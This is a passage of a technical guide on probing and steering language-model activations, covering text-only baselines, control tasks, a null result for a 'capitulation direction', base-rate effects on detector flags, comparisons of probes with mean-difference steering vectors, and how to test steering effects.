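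Many published datasets make this test hard to pass because word counts alone already detect the concept well. On the 14 public safety datasets where Wu and Wei could measure it, word counts gave AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), word counts detected sycophantic responses with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. The gap was larger for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where a detector that used activations scored 0.97 and word counts scored 0.83, because word counts don't capture how phrases such as "not bad" differ in meaning from their parts.

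The baseline should be given all the text that the model has processed up to the probed token. *Why2Speak* found that probes applied before the model reasoned barely beat a classifier trained on the prompt, but probes applied afterwards beat it easily. This is good evidence that the reasoning adds information missing from the prompt. Showing that the activations hold more information than the written reasoning would require a baseline that is given the reasoning too.

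A probe that ties with the text-only baseline provides no evidence for or against the model having the concept. For someone who just wants to flag bad outputs, relying on wording is a problem only if the wording changes.

### Control tasks

The fifth check compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe that finds parts of speech has read them from the model's representations or has simply learned which words are nouns. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "the" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

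On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have scored nearly as high by memorising. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

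Control tasks are based on the assumption that a probe's success on random labels is due only to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, after finding that a probing method that did well on its other tests was the least selective. The objection has merit because activations encode which word is present, and the random labels depend only on that.

The idea still helps when a study has an obvious nuisance variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among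 activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

### A direction that was not there

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) shows how convincing a false discovery can look. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then replied with one of four scripted objections, such as asking whether the model was sure. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. The researchers wanted to know if a model's activations just before its second answer predict whether it will switch.

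Labelling the second answer by whether it contained the correct string missed many cases where the model gave way, because a model that gives way often mentions the answer it is abandoning. Using a language model as a judge instead raised the measured rate of giving way by 18 and 24 percentage points. An early run with the judge counted no incorrect answers because the program searched the verdicts for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT". Counting how many answers received each label before training anything is a quick way to catch such bugs.

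To find the direction, Aamir and Bin Adil took the activation at the last prompt token. For each question where the model switched under some objections and held firm under others, they subtracted the average activation when it held firm from the average when it switched. They then averaged these differences over questions. Subtracting within each question removes the question's topic from the direction.

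A pilot on Qwen used 52 episodes from 13 questions, with 26 episodes of each outcome. The direction had an AUROC of 0.814 when scored on the same episodes used to compute it, and every layer gave between 0.7 and 0.8. The AUROC was 0.53 when whole questions were held out, which is within the range for shuffled labels.

They then collected more data, 355 episodes for Qwen and 313 for Llama. They had decided in advance that success required both an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions and a score more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure to detect whether the prompt contained an objection at all.

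| AUROC at the best layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the same episodes | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Whole questions held out | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled labels, mean plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Bar set in advance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Positive control, whole questions held out | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Qwen's 0.582 is slightly above the limit for shuffled labels, but this is weak evidence because it is the best result from 28 layers. The shuffled runs averaged 0.504, about what one would expect from a single layer that wasn't chosen for its score. The researchers did not test whether removing the direction changes the model's behaviour, because they had planned to do so only if the direction passed.

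### Why noise looks like a signal

Suppose the labels are meaningless and the activations are pure noise in D independent dimensions. The averages of two groups of n/2 examples will still differ by chance, by about 2√(D/n) standard deviations. Each example has also pulled its own group's average towards itself, so the examples line up along this accidental difference. If the researcher scores them with it, the result is approximately

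AUROC ≈ Φ(√(2D/n))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. More dimensions raise this score and more examples lower it. On new examples the expected AUROC is 0.5, whatever D and n are.

Qwen's activations have 1,536 coordinates. If these were independent, 52 examples would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1, but the activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. With D = 20, chosen to fit the pilot, the formula gives 0.81 for 52 examples and 0.63 for 355. Aamir and Bin Adil's score on the training episodes fell from 0.79 to 0.62 over the same increase in sample size, much as it would for pure noise. With a strong real signal, the training and held-out scores would have converged on a value well above 0.5.

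A trained probe overfits even more easily. When the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, the probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so an AUROC of 1 on the training data is not evidence that it detects the concept.

Small samples can still work if the concept is easy to read and the researcher tests on new data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on 1 to 10 positive examples. Using many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC on held-out data by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

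Aamir and Bin Adil limit their null result to one way of finding a direction, at one token, in two small models, with 40 to 48 matched questions each. The result doesn't rule out such a direction in larger models, at other tokens or in individual attention heads, or information spread over several dimensions. A regularised logistic probe might also find something that the mean difference missed. The perfect score on the control is less reassuring than it looks, because an objection makes the prompt longer and is easy to detect even in the first layers. A harder control, with a known AUROC of about 0.65, would better test whether the procedure could have found a weak signal.

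### From ranking to flagging

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations in the test datasets, and the best language model they used as a detector detected 55%.

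The threshold should be set on data not used for training or testing, with enough negatives to give a steady false positive rate. A 1% rate depends on only the two highest-scoring texts if there are 200 negatives, but on the top 20 if there are 2,000, which makes it much steadier. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also drew the validation and test data from different distributions, so that the threshold would not fit the test set by accident.

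The rarer a concept is, the smaller the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones (its false positive rate). Out of 100,000 texts, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest texts, so only about 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

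In general, if a share π of texts is positive, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For rare concepts, the false positive rate f matters far more than the recall r. In the example, increasing recall from 95% to 100% raises the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to 49%, but measuring a rate that low takes at least 10,000 negatives.

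A detector whose flags are only 9% correct is no use for blocking users or claiming that a particular answer was a lie. It can still be a good first filter, since it reduced 100,000 texts to about 1,100 and kept nearly all the deceptive ones. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 90% of the texts flagged by both would be deceptive. In practice, both checks tend to be wrong about the same texts, so the gain is smaller. Kramár and colleagues used a probe first, then sent the 8% of prompts on which it was least certain to a language model. This produced a lower error rate than using either one alone, although the uncertainty in their estimates was large.

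## Picking a direction: trained probe or mean difference

Steering with a trained probe's weights often works badly, even when the probe successfully detects the concept. Training finds the combination of coordinates that best separates the two groups, including coordinates that help only by cancelling noise. Adding those coordinates to an activation changes things unrelated to the concept.

### How a detector cancels noise

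Suppose the averages of the two groups differ by d, the mean difference, and activations scatter around both averages in the same way. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes this scatter. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together. Along a direction w, the gap between the group averages is w·d and the variance within each group is wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the direction with the largest gap relative to the scatter, so it maximises

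(w·d)² / (wᵀΣw)

Rescaling w doesn't change this ratio, so we can fix the gap at w·d = 1 and minimise wᵀΣw. At the minimum, the gradient of the scatter, 2Σw, must be a multiple of the gradient of the gap, d. This gives Σw ∝ d, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which examples vary widely. The scatter has perpendicular axes along which activations vary independently. On an axis with variance s², the discriminant's component is the mean difference's component divided by s². If one axis has seven times the variance of another and the means differ equally on both, the first axis gets a seventh of the second's weight.

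For example, take d = (2, 0) and Σ = [[4, 3], [3, 4]]. Scatter like this would arise if texts in both groups varied in formality, and formality moved both coordinates equally, on top of some independent noise. The groups have the same average second coordinate, but that coordinate still helps the detector. When it is 1 above average, the first coordinate tends to be 0.75 above average for reasons unrelated to the concept. A good detector therefore subtracts 0.75 times the second coordinate from the first. The formula gives the same answer:

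Σ⁻¹d = (8/7, −6/7), which is (0.8, −0.6) at unit length

If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)). The table also includes the first principal component of the scatter for comparison.

| Direction | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC | Change needed to raise the first coordinate by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.76 | (2, 0) |
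| Fisher discriminant (0.8, −0.6) | 1.6 | 1.06 | 0.86 | (2, −1.5) |
| First principal component (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2.65 | 0.65 | (2, 2) |

The discriminant is clearly the best detector, but steering with it lowers the second coordinate by 1.5, even though the groups don't differ there. Later layers may then respond as if the text had become less formal. Adding the mean difference moves an activation from one group's average to the other's and changes nothing else.

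A forum exchange on the claim that *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* reaches the same conclusion in terms of superposition. When features overlap, the best probe for one feature is perpendicular to the others, so it generally doesn't point in that feature's own direction. In the example, the probe would be exactly perpendicular to the formality direction if formality were the only noise.

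Multiplying the discriminant by Σ undoes the inverse and recovers the direction of the mean difference: Σ(0.8, −0.6) = (1.4, 0), which lies along d. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the covariance of all the activations together works equally well. Computing that covariance requires no labels, so a researcher who has a probe's weights but not its labelled data can still estimate the direction along which the groups differ.

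A logistic probe has the same direction as the discriminant when both groups are normally distributed with equal covariance and there is plenty of data. With less data, the direction depends on how the probe is trained. Im and Li show that when gradient descent starts from zero, the first step points roughly along the mean difference, and later steps can move well away from it. A strong penalty on the weights or a short training run should therefore keep the probe closer to the mean difference. Tuning the penalty for accuracy selects the best direction for detection, which may be a poor one for steering.

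### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of these methods, tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, and the negatives were Gemma's ordinary responses to unrelated instructions. The detection test also included harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense.

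To test steering, they had the model answer ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, then scored the responses to the other five at that strength. A language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

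| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model to rate the text, or to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Trains all the model's weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
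| Mean difference | Subtracts the group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a feature learned without labels, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, selected | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of differences | Applies PCA to differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of positives | Applies PCA to the positive group | 0.652 | 0.105 |
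| Linear probe | Trains a logistic classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make the positive responses likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference and the probe tied on detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Detection and steering scores also diverged in the two sparse autoencoder rows, where choosing the feature by how well it detected the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

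Neither direction steered nearly as well as asking the model for the concept, which scored 0.894. The mean difference worked better at the earlier of the two layers in each model (0.297 against 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.158 in the larger), while the probe scored about 0.1 at both layers in both models. A study that tests only a late layer could therefore substantially underestimate how well the mean difference steers.

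AxBench's detection task was fairly easy, since a method based on word counts scored within 0.03 of the best method. The training data also had a confound: GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so every direction trained on both may partly reflect which model wrote the text. The detection test included harder negatives also written by GPT-4o-mini, which would expose a detector that relied only on authorship, but the steering test had no similar check.

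Both models are small and belong to one family, and the steering scores depend on one language model's ratings. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. How well a method makes a model mention a bridge may also be a poor predictor of how well it makes the model less sycophantic.

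Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, ran a similar comparison on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B. They steered towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and snow. Directions computed from the vectors that a model uses to score output words generally worked better than probes or steering vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and steering vectors had picked up spurious correlations in the data. For a concept close to a single word, that word's output vector is therefore an easy alternative to try. Prompting again did better than the interventions, which often made the text less coherent.

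### Between the probe and the mean difference

Comparing steering vectors fairly is difficult because a vector can look better just by being longer. Im and Li found that, in a Llama 2 chat model, the mean difference outperformed a classifier's weights and two kinds of principal component on all seven behaviours they tested. Its accuracy averaged about 75%, against 57% for the classifier and 53% for each kind of principal component. But they chose every multiplier from the same range, 0.5 to 3, even though the principal components had length 1 and the mean difference kept its natural length. Some of the mean difference's advantage may therefore have come from changing the model's activations by a larger amount.

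They also prove that the mean difference is the best steering vector in one sense. If each negative example h₋ has a positive partner h₊, the mean difference is the vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², because an average always minimises squared error. However, a small distance between activations doesn't guarantee the desired behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker avoid the length problem by scaling every direction until it has the same side effect. They measure this side effect as the change the push causes in the model's next-word predictions on 200 Wikipedia sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then they compare how much each direction changes the target behaviour.

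They also test directions between the two ends. These have the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction adjusts fully for the scatter, like the Fisher discriminant. With a very large λ, it becomes the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the average variance is 4. Setting λ = 4 gives (0.94, −0.35) with an AUROC of 0.82, and λ = 40 gives (0.998, −0.07), almost the mean difference. Adding λI is also a practical necessity, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse.

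Sadeghi and Becker studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer about 44% of the way through the model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the odds of a positive word against a negative one.

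Detection worked best with λ at about one to three times the average variance. In that range, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. The table gives each direction's steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect when both have the same level of side effect.

| Concept | Model | λ = average variance | λ = 10 times | λ = 100 times |
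|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness, the best detector steered weakly, and no direction clearly steered better than the mean difference. Much of this follows if only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. A direction's effect is then its cosine similarity with the mean difference multiplied by how hard it can be pushed. Directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed pushing them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. This calculation correctly predicts where along the range steering works best in all six cases,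 although it underestimates some of the effects.

In the sentiment rows, most of the large apparent advantage of a direction between the two ends over the mean difference came from a mismatch in the texts. The detector used the first 120 words of a review, while steering was applied to a prompt made of the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction with λ at the average variance then steered only 22 to 54% as well as the mean difference. Anyone trying to improve on the mean difference should therefore first check that the activations come from the same kind of text, and the same token, as the steering.

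Steering and detection worked best with different directions, and this result was much more consistent than the size of any advantage. Across ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had almost no effect.

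Results were less clear for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker took the mean difference between questions that a model couldn't answer correctly and questions that it could, and steered towards "unknown". The models then declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their answer would have been wrong and uncertain, but only 2 to 5 points more often when it would have been wrong and confident. A direction chosen for detection worked almost as well in Qwen and Gemma but less well in Llama (32 points, against 44 for the mean difference). The best detector can therefore sometimes steer well, and trying it takes little effort.

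The study is also limited because it tested each truthfulness direction on the same dataset used to find it. Raising the likelihood of a true answer doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives, and the side effect on Wikipedia sentences may differ from the harm to the task.

AxBench found no gap in detection between the probe and the mean difference, while Sadeghi and Becker found a large one. The difference in data probably explains much of this disagreement. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge contains telltale words that several directions can detect. True and false answers to the same question are much more alike, so removing noise matters more.

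### Moving a direction to another model

Activations in two models have different coordinates and often different lengths, so a direction from model A can't be used directly in model B. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. A steering vector is a change in activations, so they moved it with the map from A to B. A probe needs the map from B to A, because applying A's probe to an activation from B means translating the activation into A's coordinates and then taking the dot product. This is a practical example of Yao and colleagues' point that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object.

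The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's own AUROC above 0.5. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence that directions for reading a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it. AUROC is compressed near its maximum, so a fall from 0.96 to 0.89 keeps 85% of the score above 0.5 but only 70% of the underlying separation between the groups. Measured by separation, the probe did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. All twelve comparisons come from the same three models, and nine of them were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

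### Why a push can have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction can encode a concept and still fail to produce it. They make a list of words that express the concept and ask how a small push changes the total probability of those words. If α is the strength of the push, then

change in probability ≈ α × capacity × responsiveness × alignment

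*Capacity* measures how strongly a push along the direction changes the model's output. The push changes the score of every word in the vocabulary, and capacity is the standard deviation of those changes per unit of push, with likely words counting for more. It uses the standard deviation because raising all the scores equally would leave the probabilities unchanged.

*Responsiveness* depends on the text so far, not on the direction. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. This is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.03 when q is 0.001. For example, it is difficult to make a model mention bridges in the middle of a multiplication, because words about bridges are very unlikely there.

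*Alignment* is the correlation between the changes in score and the list of concept words. It is 1 if the push raises all the concept words' scores equally and leaves the other words' scores unchanged, and negative if the push lowers the concept words' scores, on average, relative to the others.

Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering with mean differences in 16,000 passages of web text. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, the effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding a concept's vector could make the concept less likely.

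The most effective direction for a concept also changed from text to text. In most of the models, the directions for two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. So any fixed vector, however a researcher obtains it, is a compromise between contexts.

Even within one text, it matters where the vector is added. In one prompt, box A is blue, box B is green, and the model must give the colour of box A. Adding a "green" vector at the last token had high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. Adding one at the earlier word "green" had an alignment of 0.88 and raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much.

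Mean differences had 26% more capacity than trained probes. This fits the results of Sadeghi and Becker, who could push directions at the probe end 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard for the same side effect. For small pushes, that side effect is about half the square of α × capacity, so holding it constant roughly cancels out differences in capacity. Yet the truthfulness probes still steered much worse than the mean difference. Their larger problem is therefore probably poor alignment, which pushing harder wouldn't fix.

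Shafran and Geva improve the probe's steering by restricting its weights during training. They find the 128 directions to which the model's output is most sensitive on average, and after each training step they project the probe's weights back onto the space spanned by those directions. This raised the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, but lowered the median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. The improved probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, so the method is mainly useful when the same vector has to both detect and steer. Finding the 128 directions requires many backward passes through the model, while the mean difference requires none.

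### Principal components and optimised vectors

PCA did poorly in AxBench and in Im and Li's study, probably because the concept is often not what varies most in the activations. In the two-coordinate example, the first principal component is the direction of formality. Im and Li found something similar in real activations for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, where the positive and negative examples differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the principal component. PCA is still useful for data without labels, but with labels there is little reason to prefer it to subtracting two averages.

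A vector found by gradient descent can steer much better or much worse than the mean difference, depending on the training objective. In AxBench, the supervised steering vector, which was trained only to make the positive responses more likely, scored 0.026 on steering. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, more than twice the mean difference's score. It also trains a vector to make the positive responses more likely, but it trains the same vector to detect the concept. During training, the steering strength depends on the vector's readings at the tokens where the concept is strongest, and a penalty keeps the readings at other tokens small.

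In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan optimise a vector on a single example. They argue that large contrast sets are often impractical to build and may contain spurious correlations. Using one example avoids matching two groups, but a vector with thousands of adjustable coordinates can easily fit something peculiar to that example. It therefore needs testing on many other prompts.

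*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) acknowledges that optimised vectors can give strong control, but lists three drawbacks: training is more complex, there are more settings to tune, and the vectors are harder to interpret. The last is a serious problem for a study of what a model represents. Gradient descent can reach the target output by any route, including one that the model never takes by itself, so its success is weak evidence of how the model normally represents the concept.

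### Which direction to extract

For detection, a logistic probe with a tuned penalty is the best starting point, with the mean difference as a baseline. If the two score about the same, as they do in AxBench, the mean difference is the simpler choice.

For steering, the default direction should be the mean difference, computed from the same kind of text and at the same token position as the intervention. It is easier to interpret than an optimised vector because any confound in it must come from a difference between the two groups of examples, which the researcher can inspect. An optimised vector is worth the extra work when the researcher wants to change the behaviour as much as possible and doesn't need to explain the change, though even then prompting should be tried first.

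There is rarely a good reason to use one vector for both detection and steering, since the probe and the mean difference can be computed from the same saved activations. If a study does need a single vector, a λ of about ten times the average variance is a reasonable compromise. For truthfulness in Llama, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01 from its best value and kept 74% of the mean difference's steering effect, while the best detector kept 21%.

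## Testing whether a direction has a causal role

Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activations is enough to change its behaviour, and ablation tests whether the model relies on that direction. The results can differ because a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour, so adding one direction can cause the behaviour even if removing that direction doesn't stop it. A researcher who wants to say that a model uses a direction therefore needs both tests.

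### The steering test

The researcher first chooses a layer and tokens, using validation prompts that are excluded from the final score. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test. They tried every layer, and the best one hardly changed between behaviours, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B for all of them. A researcher studying several behaviours in one model can probably test every layer on one or two of them and reuse the best layer for the rest.

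The next step is to try a range of strengths, both positive and negative. Tan and colleagues used seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, taking its slope as the vector's effect. Positive strengths alone can mislead, because any large push disturbs a model. If f(α) is how often the behaviour occurs at strength α, then for modest pushes

f(α) ≈ f(0) + aα + bα²

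The term aα reverses with the sign of the push, as the effect of a concept should. The term bα² is the same for both signs, as general disruption would be. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

f(α) − f(−α) = 2aα

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "swing" for the difference between the result of pushing a model forwards along a direction and the result of pushing it equally far backwards. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 40% of the time without a push, 55% after a forward push, and 54% after an equal backward push. The swing is one point, but someone who tried only the forward push would report a 15-point effect.

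Kocielnik and colleagues compared every swing with those of eight random directions per model, added at the same layers and strengths. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. This threshold matches the two-sided 1% cutoff of a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, and it is high partly because eight values give a rough estimate of the spread. Ranking the swings is simpler. A useless vector has a 1 in 9 chance of producing a larger swing than all eight random ones, a 1 in 20 chance with 19 random ones, and a 1 in 100 chance with 99.

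Random directions are a weak control. A random vector spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions, while real activations vary mostly along far fewer, so later layers may hardly respond to most of the random vector. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels in the contrast set, recompute the mean difference and rescale it to the original vector's length. The result points along directions in which real activations vary, but has no consistent relation to the concept.

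Steering too strongly ruins the model's text, so the researcher should also set a limit on side effects before the sweep. Sadeghi and Becker measure the change in next-word predictions on neutral text, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything. Fluency ratings and accuracy on an unrelated task can catch damage that this measure misses. The test should also include cases that the model already handles correctly, since such cases showed that a vector Yuan and Vlachos used had only seemed to repair a model's reasoning.

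The researcher then picks a strength within the limit and scores it once on held-out prompts, some of which should differ in wording or format from the contrast set. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked, but less well on average. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

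### How reliable steering is

Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual prompts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that in several of their 40 datasets, steering lowered the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the other answer, on almost half the prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets with the same Llama 2 model. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

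If the effect averaged 1 and varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2.3, one would expect the score to move the wrong way on a third of prompts, even though the average alone would look like a clear success. A score can fall without changing the model's answer, so not all of these prompts get a worse response, but a study should report what share of them moved the wrong way.

Braun also looked for signs in the contrast data that predict which behaviours will steer well. One is agreement among the pairs, measured by the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference. The other is how well the two groups separate along the mean difference:

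d′ = gap between the group averages / standard deviation within the groups

Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both measures went with larger effects and fewer prompts moving the wrong way. For the six most steerable behaviours, between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt format used to build the vector, compared with about half for the six least steerable.

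When the pairs' differences point in different directions, much of each difference cancels out in the average, so the gap between the two groups' means shrinks. If every difference had length 1, the length of the mean difference would equal the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean.

It is better to measure d′ along the mean difference than along a trained classifier, unless the classifier is tested on new data. Braun also tried classifiers, which separated the groups completely even for behaviours where steering worked badly, probably because each classifier had 4,096 weights to fit only 1,000 activations.

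Neither sign predicts which prompts steering will backfire on. Vectors from different prompt formats were largely effective on the same behaviours, with many correlations above 0.8. The correlations across individual prompts were much lower, and for some pairs of formats they were negative. These results come from multiple-choice questions and one model from 2023, so both signs need checking on free text before anyone relies on them.

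### What a push changes

A steering result applies only to the outcome that the researcher measured. Kocielnik and colleagues show how much this matters for risk-taking. They added the same vectors to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when the models filled in questionnaires about personality and willingness to take risks, and when they played two games. In the games, a player can earn more with each further card or pump of a balloon, but may lose everything.

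The vectors came from four kinds of contrast data. The swings below are in standard deviations of the swings from random vectors, so a value under about 3.5 is hard to distinguish from a random vector's effect.

| What the contrast data described | Median swing in the games | Median swing in the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
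| The model's own bold and cautious choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| People who seek or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed the models' answers to questionnaires about themselves but not how they played games. These vectors passed the random-direction test in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, and in none of the 40 combinations for the games. Stronger steering didn't change the game results. A researcher who tested a "caution" vector built this way only with a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that it makes a model cautious.

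Vectors built from the models' own choices did the reverse. They also kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched to the other game, so they seem to represent a way of playing one game rather than a general appetite for risk.

Only the vectors from instructions affected both outcomes, and much of that effect came from a confound. An instruction to take risks in the card game is also an instruction to choose large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues and subtracted the vectors' components along those directions before steering. After the subtraction, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games, while the own-choice vectors kept 74%.

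Adding together a vector that raises risk-taking in the games and one that lowers it in the questionnaires, or the reverse, moved the two outcomes in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The study covers one trait and measures behaviour from the probabilities of single decisions, so longer tasks might give different results.

### The ablation test

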